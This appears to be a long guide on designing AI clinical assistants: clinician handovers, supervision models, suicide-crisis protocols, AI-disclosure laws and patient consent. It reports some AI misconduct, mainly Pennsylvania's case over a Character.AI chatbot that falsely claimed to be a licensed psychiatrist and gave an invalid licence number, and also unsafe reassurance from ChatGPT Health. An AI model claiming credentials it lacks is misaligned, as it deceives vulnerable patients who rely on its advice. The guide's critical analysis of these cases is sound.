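Hospitals have tested structured summaries for when one doctor hands patients to another at the end of a shift. The best-known scheme, I-PASS, covers the severity of illness, a patient summary, a list of actions and plans for what might go wrong. The receiver then repeats the main points. Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced it in nine children's hospitals and reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while the spoken handovers took no longer.

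The study compared each hospital before and after the change, so other improvements could have contributed. The programme also included training and observation, so a template alone might achieve less. A 2018 review by Martin Müller and colleagues found moderate evidence that a simpler scheme, SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), improves safety, especially in telephone calls. Neither result comes from an AI handing over to a human, but in any of these handovers the receiver has to act on a case they have not been handling.

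### Acknowledgement and follow-up

A summary sent to a clinician may go unread. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE interviewed patients before urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic, and staff then emailed the transcript and summary to the clinician. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians reported having had no chance to review either before the visit. These patients had an appointment anyway, so little was lost, but a similar failure with a suicidal patient could be fatal.

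A handover is complete only when a named person accepts it, for example by pressing a button that records their name and the time. Until then, the service remains responsible for the case and the timer keeps running. For urgent cases, the clinician should also confirm the main points, as in I-PASS. Accepting ten cases at once would complete the handovers in the software but would not help anyone.

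The service may also lose contact with the patient. The venlafaxine patient may close the app, ignore a call from an unknown number or lose her connection. The service has to decide beforehand how many times to call, whether to text, when to ring an emergency contact and when to ask the police or a mobile crisis team to check on her. A patient with a mismatched label may need only a message the next morning. The case should stay open until someone reaches the patient or a clinician records why the service has stopped trying.

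### Five ways to staff the handover

Services differ in how much of the conversation a clinician sees and how soon.

| Model | Example | When a clinician sees the conversation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live watching | AMIE in the Boston clinic | While it happens | Occupies one physician per patient |
| Review before advice | g-AMIE | After the interview, before any diagnosis or plan reaches the patient | An emergency waits for the review unless a separate alarm exists |
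| Review soon after each reply | Mo, from the French health insurer Alan | Within 15 minutes | The patient may already have acted on the reply |
| Monitored chats | Therabot, a therapy chatbot | After the messages have gone out | Depends on how quickly staff read them |
| Queue | A refill service after its first review phase | Only when the AI hands over the case | Nobody promptly sees the cases that the AI misses |

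Having physicians watch every conversation live is the safest option but takes the most time. If each conversation lasts 20 minutes, watching 1,000 of them takes about 333 hours. A queue, in which clinicians review only the conversations the AI hands over, takes the least time. If the AI hands over 5% of the same conversations and each review takes ten minutes, clinicians need about eight hours, but patients' safety then depends on the AI detecting the danger.

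Brodeur and colleagues report that a physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. That delay is acceptable for a question about a rash but not for one about chest pain, because a patient having a heart attack could follow bad advice for up to 15 minutes before a physician reviews it.

In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues reported a trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Staff monitored the chatbot and contacted participants after an unsafe reply or a sign of immediate danger. The staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. A service for similar patients should therefore expect to intervene regularly.

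A service can combine these models. For example, a refill service could use a queue for most patients and live monitoring for anyone who mentions self-harm, even if their answer turns out to be reassuring.

### The AMIE clinic study

The Boston study gives the closest look at live watching. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults who had agreed to take part completed a text conversation with AMIE, up to five days before their appointment. A physician watched each conversation over a video call with the patient's screen shared, and kept his or her own camera off. Seven physicians took turns. They had instructions to interrupt if they saw any of four things:

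- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress caused by the interaction with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to end the session

Brodeur and colleagues report that none of the 100 conversations met any of these criteria. This is encouraging, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a problem that occurs in one or two of every hundred conversations. If 3% of conversations needed a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be about 5% (0.97^100). The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 300 stops in 10,000 conversations.

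The team also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because responses were slow. Each model therefore had no stops in about 50 conversations, which is compatible with a true stop rate as high as nearly 6%.

The patients were also at lower risk than the public. Clinic staff had judged that none needed emergency care, and the study excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. No patient went from AMIE to emergency care, so the study could not show how AMIE handles a real emergency.

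Even this screening missed two people who, during the conversation, turned out to meet the exclusion criteria, one because of pregnancy and one because of a mental health concern. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the clinic's records differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. An assistant that turns off its suicide trigger because someone has booked an appointment for a sore knee would make the same mistake of relying on the recorded reason.

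The supervisors also spoke up three times without stopping a conversation. They asked one patient about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, explained to another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. An unsupervised patient would have missed the first two kinds of help. Two cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%, so a service planning to remove live supervision should arrange another way to provide that help.

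### Review before advice reaches the patient

g-AMIE separates the interview from the advice. The AI takes the history, gives no individual diagnosis or treatment plan, and tells the patient that a doctor will review the conversation. It then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary-care doctor reads both beside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

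Vedadi and colleagues tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. A group of early-career primary-care doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked under the same restrictions. Experienced doctors reviewed all the notes without knowing who had done the interview.

Each scenario came with a list of ten red-flag symptoms that a good interviewer should ask about. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, more than the two groups of clinicians (40.0% and 51.7%), but it still missed over a third. The reviewing doctor cannot easily make up for these omissions, so the interface should list the red flags that the AI did not ask about.

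The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's draft message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians preferred its diagnoses and plans to those of both human groups. Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

The acceptance rate overstates how reliable the review was. The independent physicians rated the reviewer's decision favourably in only half of the g-AMIE cases, though this was a higher share than for either human group. The reviewers' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 21.7% of scenarios and better in fewer than 7%. However, their edits often added advice to seek more urgent care, which is the most useful correction for a handover.

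The comparison probably understates what clinicians can do, because they had to interview patients by text and withhold their opinions, which is not how they normally work. The patients were also actors, so the comparison did not capture the risk of a patient's condition worsening while a note waited for review.

Read literally, g-AMIE's rule against individual medical advice would stop it from telling a patient to call an ambulance in an emergency. A real service therefore needs a written exception for emergencies, with an alarm that interrupts the interview before the note is finished.

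### Legion Health's 24 business hours

According to TechRepublic, Legion Health's agreement requires urgent reviews to reach a provider queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, so a patient who reports suicidal thoughts at six on a Friday evening might not enter the queue until Wednesday afternoon. If every hour of a weekday counts, the deadline is Monday evening. In both cases, the deadline covers only reaching the queue, and a clinician may open the case later.

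Utah's public descriptions suggest a much faster handover than the agreement requires. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its summary that the system will "immediately escalate" hard stops to a human clinician, and on its web page about Legion that any such risk triggers "immediate review by a licensed clinician". Legion may well respond within minutes, but a patient can hold the company only to the limit in the agreement.

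The limit is adequate for some triggers and dangerous for others.

| Trigger | Is the limit soon enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | No | The danger can pass or become fatal before the case reaches the queue |
| Mania or hypomania | No | The patient may keep taking the antidepressant and make ruinous decisions over a weekend |
| Severe side effects | No | A seizure or serotonin syndrome needs emergency care |
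| Pregnancy | Only with enough tablets left and clear advice not to stop suddenly | The patient needs a considered decision more than an instant one |
| Worsening symptoms | Rarely | The patient may become suicidal while waiting |
| Identity or prescription mismatch | Usually, if the patient has several days' supply | The main risk is running out |
| Pharmacist's concern | No, if the patient is at the counter | The pharmacist has to decide whether to dispense |
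| Patient's request for a human | Not safely | The patient need not give a reason, so the reason could be urgent |

The timescale is especially short for suicidal thoughts. In a 2009 study, Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 people after a suicide attempt. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of that attempt and the attempt. People may misremember how long this took, and the study excluded those who died, but a limit measured in days is clearly too long for this group.

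Utah has another route that may be quicker. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that patients in any active pilot can request a free telehealth consultation with a physician at any hour. A suicidal patient who asks for a human might therefore reach one sooner than a patient whose answers set off the hard stop. Sending both patients to the same on-call physician would fix this.

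Doctronic's agreement promises "immediate physician attention" for urgent cases but sets no time limit. Its benchmarks include the time from a patient's request to the pharmacy receiving the prescription, but not how long an escalated patient waits for a physician, so a company could meet every benchmark while urgent cases went unread.

Contracts should set a separate time limit for each level of urgency and count the time until a clinician reaches the patient. Companies should report the longest waits as well as the median, because the median is still five minutes if nine patients wait five minutes and the tenth waits nine hours.

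### Suicidal crisis

Showing a hotline banner, making a live transfer and calling emergency services are different actions, and designers should not substitute one for another.

A banner gives the patient a number to call and leaves the decision to her. It costs almost nothing, but it may not appear, as ChatGPT Health's inconsistent banner shows. Better wording can increase the number of people who seek help. In a 2019 trial on the peer-support platform Koko, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock compared a plain list of crisis services with a short automated exchange that addressed people's reasons for not using them, such as fear of the police arriving. People who received the exchange were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service. The result relied on users' own reports, and those who replied may have differed from those who did not.

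In a live transfer, the assistant or a staff member connects the patient to a clinician or crisis counsellor and stays until that person answers. The patient does not have to make the call herself or explain everything again. There is little direct evidence on transfers from chatbots, but contact with a trained person seems to help. In a 2007 study of 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines, Madelyn Gould and colleagues found that callers' distress and intent to die fell during the call. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have improved without the call.

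Contact after the handover may also matter. In a 2018 study of American veterans who came to emergency departments, Barbara Stanley and colleagues found that suicidal behaviour over six months was about 45% less common among those who received a written safety plan and follow-up calls than among those who received usual care. The hospitals chose which care to offer, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the result is a good reason to schedule a call for the next day instead of closing the case once the transfer succeeds.

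A call to emergency services is appropriate when a patient has taken an overdose, has begun an attempt, or is about to make one and will not cooperate. The call can save a life, but it may also bring armed police to the door or lead to an involuntary hospital stay, and a frightened patient may never disclose suicidal thoughts again. Crisis counsellors usually have other options. Gould and colleagues reported in 2016 that counsellors gained the caller's cooperation in about 76% of calls involving imminent risk and sent help without it in about 25%. An assistant should therefore hand the venlafaxine patient over to a clinician first, and a human should normally decide whether to send an ambulance against her wishes.

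### Crisis-protocol laws and the January 2026 settlements

California and New York require operators of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or other relationships, to have a protocol that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Neither law requires a live transfer, and a banner could satisfy the referral duty. California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but this count will not measure how many users reached anyone.

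Utah takes a softer approach to mental health chatbots. Its 2025 law gives a company a defence against certain claims if it files a written safety policy with the state and follows it. The policy must include a way to respond in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. Companies submit it using the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026).

A refill assistant may fall outside all these laws, because it offers neither companionship nor therapy. Its clinicians still owe patients the ordinary professional standard of care, and a court would probably expect a psychiatric service to have a plan for suicidal patients even if the chatbot laws don't require one.

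Failing to plan for a handover can lead to lawsuits. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle cases that families had brought in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The best-known case was brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. She alleged that Character.AI lacked adequate safeguards and did not respond properly when he wrote about killing himself.

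The parties did not publish the terms, and no court decided whether the missing safeguards had caused the deaths, so the settlements set no legal standard for crisis protocols. But a federal judge had allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in May 2025, and companies therefore cannot assume that courts will dismiss such cases early. A clinical service could be in a weaker legal position than a companion app, since it invites patients to disclose symptoms and employs people who know what suicidal thoughts mean.

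### Nights, unknown locations and services without clinicians

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT took place outside normal clinic hours. A clinical assistant that is available all night will probably make many of its handovers outside those hours too.

A small service can cover nights with one on-call clinician. If she handles three urgent handovers of 20 minutes each in a ten-hour night, she is busy for a tenth of the night, so about one patient in ten would find her on another call. A second clinician or a nurse line, under contract, could take that patient's call. A service that cannot afford this should close its refill function at night and show emergency numbers, instead of collecting warning signs that nobody will read until morning.

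A patient's location can prevent a handover even when a clinician is free. One participant in the Boston study lost her telehealth appointment because she was outside Massachusetts. Legion's pilot covers only Utah residents who are physically in the state, according to TechRepublic, so a Utah patient who becomes suicidal while visiting Nevada may need a different clinician. The service should arrange cover for such cases in advance, because it is dangerous to turn away someone in crisis for being outside the service area.

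A clinician in Salt Lake City who dials 911 for a patient in Las Vegas reaches her local dispatch centre, which cannot send its own ambulance to the patient. She needs the direct number of the dispatch centre near the patient, and she needs the patient's current address. An IP address may point to the wrong city, and a home address on file does not help if the patient is in a hotel.

The assistant should ask for the patient's current location and a callback number at the start of every conversation. When a warning sign triggers a handover, it should confirm both. If the patient refuses to give a location, a clinician or crisis counsellor should keep the patient talking and ask again.

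A product with no clinicians cannot complete these steps, but it can make help easier to reach. It can show the right emergency number for the user's country, open the phone's dialler with one tap, suggest a friend to call, and ask in the next message whether the user got through. OpenAI has gone somewhat further for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Since September 2025, it has been able to alert the parent when its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Unlike a hotline, a parent can go to the teenager in person, but the parent may not know how to help, and in some families may be part of the danger.

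An AI clinical assistant must never tell a user that it has "alerted someone" when it has not, because a user who believes help is coming may stop looking for it.

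## Telling patients that they are speaking with an AI

Patients cannot reliably tell whether a person or a program wrote a reply. In 2023, Oded Nov and colleagues showed 392 American adults ten replies to patients' questions, five from health-care providers and five from ChatGPT. Participants identified the source correctly about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An assistant therefore has to tell patients that it is an AI. A line in the terms of service is not enough, because few people read them.

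### When to disclose

The assistant should first disclose that it is an AI before it asks any health questions. A woman who has typed that she drinks a bottle of wine a night cannot take it back when she learns that she was telling an AI.

The assistant should tell patients again after a break that they are speaking with an AI. Someone who returns two weeks later may have forgotten, or may have talked to a nurse in the same app since. A different family member may also be using the phone. If clinicians and the AI share one chat window, the notice should appear at the start of every session.

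If a patient asks "Are you real?", the assistant should say plainly that it is an AI. Many patients will ask less directly, for example "Are you the nurse I spoke to on Tuesday?" or "How long have you been a doctor?" The assistant should correct the assumption behind those questions too. A language model may answer as if the assumption were true, so it is safer for program code to detect such questions and send a fixed reply.

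### When a human joins or leaves

Suppose a clinician, Dr Shah, takes over the chat with the venlafaxine patient from the previous section. If the screen does not show the change, the patient may dismiss his request to unlock the door for her sister as automated text. She may also not realise that she can now ask questions the AI would not answer, such as whether to take tonight's tablet.

Some people tell a program things they would hide from a person. If a clinician is reading the conversation, the patient should therefore know before she types her next message, even if the clinician only watches.

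It is more dangerous when a clinician leaves the chat unannounced. If Dr Shah leaves at eleven and the AI takes over again, the patient may write "I've taken them" twenty minutes later, believing that a doctor will see it. The screen should show that Dr Shah has left, that the patient is chatting with the AI again, and which number to call in an emergency.

The software records which account sent each message, so ordinary code can label every one. A reply that the AI drafted and a clinician approved needs its own label, such as "Drafted by AI, checked by Dr Shah".

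### Words, manner and voice

In a notice to patients, "I'm an AI program, not a person" is clearer than "virtual assistant", "digital nurse" or "your care team", any of which could describe a human working remotely. The notice should also state what the AI cannot do, because a patient who knows she is talking to software may still assume that it has read her medical record.

An assistant with a clinician's title or manner can mislead patients even if it correctly discloses that it is an AI. For example, it might be called "Dr Sam", have a picture of a woman in a white coat, and write "In my experience, this settles within a week." Patients see the disclaimer only once, but they see these signs of a medical career in every message. Artificial typing pauses and phrases like "let me ask a colleague" have the same effect. An assistant can say "I" without misleading anyone, but it should not claim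 to have a body, a personal history or a profession.

Developers should show the disclaimer in a fixed label on the screen rather than leave it to the language model. Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 26% of models' answers to medical questions contained a disclaimer in 2022, compared with about 1% in 2025. A fixed label appears whichever model is used.

Callers cannot see a written label, and synthetic voices can sound human. The assistant should therefore say in its first sentence that it is an AI, then pause in case the caller is talking over it. It should say so again if the call passes to a clinician and back.

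### Utah's disclosure rules

The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a company dealing with consumers to disclose its use of AI only if the person clearly asks. Anyone providing services in a licensed occupation, such as medicine or pharmacy, must disclose it prominently, without being asked, if the interaction is "high-risk". They must do so in writing before a written exchange starts and aloud at the start of a spoken one.

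The high-risk condition dates from 2025. Before then, according to the National Law Review, licensed professionals had to disclose whenever a client was interacting with generative AI in a regulated service. The change makes little difference to clinical assistants, because an interaction counts as high-risk if the AI collects health data or gives personalised medical advice.

Designers should work from the text of Utah's statute rather than from summaries, which can differ from it. Gluck (2025), in *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, describes high-risk interactions as those that both collect sensitive data and give personalised advice, but under the current text either is enough. She also says an assistant can qualify for the law's safe harbour by disclosing either at the outset or throughout. The statute protects an assistant from enforcement of the disclosure rules only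 if it does both. A breach can cost up to $2,500, and a company cannot defend itself under consumer law by arguing that the AI made the false statement.

The law has two gaps. The stricter duty falls on "an individual" providing the service, so if an AI handles a renewal and no clinician speaks to the patient, it is unclear who must disclose. The law also applies only to systems that produce unscripted output with "limited or no human oversight". A company whose clinicians watch every chat could argue that its assistant is exempt, although the patient would be just as likely to mistake it for a person.

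Under the Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025), a company that provides a mental health chatbot must tell users that they are speaking with an AI before they can access any feature, again if they have been away for more than seven days, and whenever they ask. Gluck notes that the law covers chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. A refill service could still adopt the seven-day rule at almost no cost.

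Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires much more. Once a patient asks for a renewal, and before the AI goes any further with it, Doctronic must give:

- its name and contact details
- notice that the patient is interacting with generative AI
- a precise account of how it will use and share all of the patient's data, including the conversation
- a way to complain to the state's AI office

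The patient must acknowledge this notice before using any function. The agreement covers only renewals, so it does not require the notice for someone who chats with Doctronic about a headache and never asks for a renewal. It also does not require Doctronic to repeat the notice after a break.

### California's two laws

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), specifies where the AI notice must appear in each medium. It must come at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on display throughout a chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Each communication must also explain clearly how to contact a human. Messages about billing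 or appointment times are exempt.

California's disclosure law also exempts any message that a licensed clinician has "read and reviewed". A California clinic using a design like g-AMIE's would have to disclose the AI during the interview, but could send the diagnosis and plan without a notice because a doctor had checked them. It isn't clear from the text whether the clinician must review a message before the patient sees it, which matters for a service like Mo, whose physicians read replies up to 15 minutes later.

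The argument for the exemption is that a clinician who approves a message takes responsibility for it, but clinicians can approve messages carelessly. In a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors handled AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. A patient who knew that an AI had drafted the message might have more reason to question a dose that looked wrong.

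The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits an AI system's advertising or behaviour from implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice, but it does not require any notice that the patient is speaking with an AI. The law also extends existing restrictions on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI, so it covers consumer chatbots that no clinic runs, which AB 3030 does not. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so displaying the name "Dr Sam" at the top of 10,000 chats could be very expensive for a company.

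Licensing boards enforce the law and can ask a court for an injunction. The Medical Board of California (2025) planned to create a code for tracking complaints about such systems. A system that has a friendly bedside manner but uses no title is harder to judge, and the law does not specify how much of that manner implies a licence.

### The European Union's rule

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply an interactive AI system to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The disclosure must be clear and made no later than the first interaction. Because the duty falls on the supplier, a hospital that buys an assistant should receive one with the disclosure built in.

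The European Commission (2026) confirms that these obligations apply from 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed only some of the duties under Article 50. According to EY, existing generative systems have until 2 December 2026 to label their content, but that extension does not cover the duty to tell patients that they are talking to AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that Article 50 applies whether or not the Act classes a system as high-risk.

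Suppliers need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. According to RAPS, the Commission's guidelines give the example of certain diagnostic systems meant only for trained health professionals. Suppliers of patient-facing assistants should not rely on this exception, because a frightened or elderly patient may not realise they are speaking with an AI, even if it seems obvious to the designer.

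| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, licensed occupations | The person providing the service | A personal duty on the professional |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | The chatbot's supplier | A new notice after seven days away |
| Doctronic agreement | Doctronic | Acknowledgement, an account of data use and a route for complaints |
| California AB 3030 | Clinics and other health facilities | Instructions for reaching a human; a spoken notice at the end of a call as well as the start |
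| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers | No title or phrase implying a licensed human |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The system's supplier | Disclosure built into interactive AI of every kind, not only in health care |

None of the six requires the service to announce that a human has joined or left. A company that operates in several jurisdictions can build one version that meets the strictest rule on each point, but it will have to add those two announcements on its own initiative.

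### Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania and its medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over a chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

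The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could judge if medication might help, and it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave a licence number that the state says is not valid.

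Pennsylvania alleges unlawful practice of medicine and wants a court order to stop it. The complaint does not allege that the chatbot harmed anyone, and the state's Medical Practice Act does not require harm for such an order. Claiming to be authorised to practise is itself a violation, whether the advice is good or bad.

Character.AI declined to comment on Pennsylvania's lawsuit. Its spokesperson told Engadget that users create the characters for entertainment and role-play. The spokesperson added that every chat carries prominent disclaimers that a character is not a real person and that users should treat what it says as fiction (*Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*).

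This defence is partly reasonable, because people also use the site to talk to pirates and film villains, and a description that begins "You are her patient" invites users to play a part. But the investigator asked a direct factual question about a licence and got a specific, false answer. A depressed user cannot tell from a banner about fiction which sentences to disbelieve. The National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) warns that disclaimers may not protect a product that lets its bots claim credentials or give false licence numbers.

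The case was still before the Commonwealth Court on 18 August 2026, according to *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026). Whatever the court decides, a clinical service could not use the same defence, because patients are meant to believe its advice. Its developers should ask the assistant the investigator's questions and treat any claim to hold a licence as a serious fault.

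### What disclosure does to patients

In the most relevant study of AI-drafted messages, published in 2025, Joanna Cavalier and colleagues surveyed 1,455 members of the Duke University health system's patient advisory group. Participants read replies to a refill request, a question about a side effect and a question about a possible cancer. A human or an AI had written each reply, and the researchers varied what they told participants about its author.

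Participants rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher than human ones on a five-point satisfaction scale and felt more cared for by them. Learning that an AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by only about 0.1 points. If the two effects add, a reply labelled as AI-written would still score about 0.2 points above a human one. The AI's replies were longer and more detailed, which probably explains part of the preference. The participants were volunteers imagining that they were patients.

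Labels may have more effect on whether people follow advice. In two experiments reported by Moritz Reis and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, 2,280 participants read identical medical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, and were less willing to follow it, even when the label also mentioned a doctor. A service that labels its messages "Drafted by AI, checked by Dr Shah" may therefore meet the same reluctance.

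The largest effect of disclosure comes from a sales experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues reported in 2019, in which a financial company called more than 6,200 customers to offer them a loan. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as skilled staff, but telling customers at the start of the call that they were speaking with a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%. The effect may be smaller in a clinic, because a patient who needs tablets has more reason to continue than someone who receives an unwanted sales call. Disclosing later in the call reduced sales less, but a clinic that did this would be collecting health information from patients who believed they were speaking with a person.

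Disclosure can also make people more candid. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, 239 adults talked to an animated interviewer. Some believed software ran the interviewer, while others believed a person operated it. Those who believed it was software reported less fear of revealing things about themselves, tried less hard to make a good impression, and showed sadness more openly. The participants were laboratory volunteers, but the finding suggests some patients would more readily admit to missed doses or heavy drinking if they knew no person was asking.

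### The risk to good advice

The Reis experiments support a serious objection to disclosure, which is that patients may be less likely to follow correct advice if they know it came from an AI. In a hypothetical example, an assistant correctly tells 1,000 people to go to hospital. If 800 would go after an unlabelled message but only 760 after a labelled one, 40 people who needed treatment would stay at home because of the label. The experiments can't supply real figures because they measured what people said they would do in a scenario, not what ill patients did.

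Hiding the AI would also make patients less likely to doubt bad advice. In a 2025 study by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues, 300 participants rated medical answers without knowing who had written them. They trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers, and many were willing to follow harmful advice. If an assistant tells someone with worsening asthma to wait two days, as ChatGPT Health did in the Mount Sinai test, some distrust could save the patient's life.

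Patients should therefore trust the assistant more when it sends them to hospital than when it reassures them, and the service can tell them this in its opening message. For urgent advice, a clinician can also call and repeat it, so that patients who doubt the AI hear it from a person. Hiding the AI would be risky in any case, because patients who found out might stop trusting the clinic's doctors too.

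### A model opening message

The following message suits a refill service in Utah, run by an imaginary company called Larkfield.

> Hello, I'm Larkfield's refill assistant. I'm an AI program, not a person. If this could be an emergency, call 911 now; if you're thinking about suicide, call or text 988. I can renew some medicines you already take, but I can't examine you, start a new medicine or change a dose. No clinician reads this chat unless I hand it over or you ask. To reach a clinician at any time, press "Talk to a person". You'll see their name when they join and a notice when they leave. If I tell you to get urgent help, please get it right away. If I say something can wait and you're still worried, ask for a clinician. We keep your answers in your medical record and share them with your pharmacy; press "Your data" to see every other way we use them. You can contact Larkfield at [number],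 or complain to Utah's AI office at [number]. Press "I've read this" to continue.

| Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Hello, I'm Larkfield's refill assistant." | Names the responsible company and the task, with no human name or medical title |
| "I'm an AI program, not a person." | Leaves no room for a remote human worker |
| "If this could be an emergency…" | Comes early because a patient in danger may stop reading |
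| "I can renew some medicines…" | States the limits before the patient relies on the assistant |
| "No clinician reads this chat…" | Stops the patient from assuming that someone is watching |
| "To reach a clinician…" | Gives a route that works from the first minute |
| "You'll see their name…" | Promises notice of both changes, which the software must then deliver |
| "If I tell you to get urgent help…" | Counters the tendency to discount AI advice where that could be fatal |
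| "If I tell you something can wait…" | Invites doubt where a wrong answer would do most harm |
| "We keep your answers…" | Gives the main uses at once and the full account one tap away |
| "You can contact Larkfield…" | Gives the patient somewhere to complain besides the chat |
| "Press 'I've read this'…" | Records that the notice appeared; agreeing to AI care is a separate choice |

The wording must match how the service runs. While physicians still check every renewal, the fifth sentence should read "A doctor will check your renewal before it goes to the pharmacy." The first three sentences should fit on a phone screen without scrolling, and "AI assistant" should stay visible at the top of the chat.

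The full message would take about a minute to read aloud, so a telephone service needs a shorter one: "Hello, this is Larkfield's AI assistant. I'm a computer program, not a person. If this is an emergency, hang up and call 911. Say 'clinician' at any time to speak to a person." This takes about 13 seconds. The service can send the rest by text message and wait for the caller to acknowledge it before asking about symptoms.

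## Asking for opt-in consent

A patient who presses "I've read this" on Larkfield's opening message confirms only that she saw the notice. She has not agreed to let an AI make decisions about her tablets or to let the company train software on her answers. Many services use a single "Continue" button for the acknowledgement and both kinds of consent.

### Three acts behind one button

A patient can be told about the AI without having to decide anything, but she does have to decide whether to let it assess or treat her, and whether to let the company use her data for anything beyond her care. She may agree to one and not the other. For example, a man may be happy for an AI to renew his blood-pressure tablets but not want his account of his drinking to train the next version. If one button covers both, he can't have the AI renew his tablets without also agreeing to the training.

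Doctronic's contract shows how hard it can be to tell patients clearly how their data will be used. It forbids the company to sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymous form. Doctronic has also said publicly that it will not train future models on patient data, according to JD Supra. But the safety plan attached to the contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". The two statements may be compatible if the outcomes are only totals, but a patient could not tell. The company must also send the state excerpts from a random sample of cases, with identifying details removed, and patients should know this before they type anything.

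The same button can also commit patients to a legal waiver they haven't noticed. Agreeing to AI care should never include agreeing not to sue. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the other two terms for AI renewals. Courts have long distrusted such waivers in medicine. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce one that a hospital had made a condition of admission.

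### What valid consent requires

Medical consent is valid only if the patient has the relevant information, understands it, has the mental capacity to decide and is free to refuse.

Many American courts ask what a reasonable patient would want to know, a standard from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). For an AI refill, that probably includes who makes the decision, whether a doctor checks it, what the AI cannot see, and other ways to get the medicine. It may also include how often the AI is right, but those figures soon go out of date. In January 2026 a state spokesperson said Doctronic's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). That figure probably comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, which did not test renewals. In the pilot itself, the figure after five months was 91%.

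Missed check-ups are an easily overlooked risk of renewing prescriptions by chat. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up. A woman who renews by chat for two years may miss the visit that would have revealed her diabetes.

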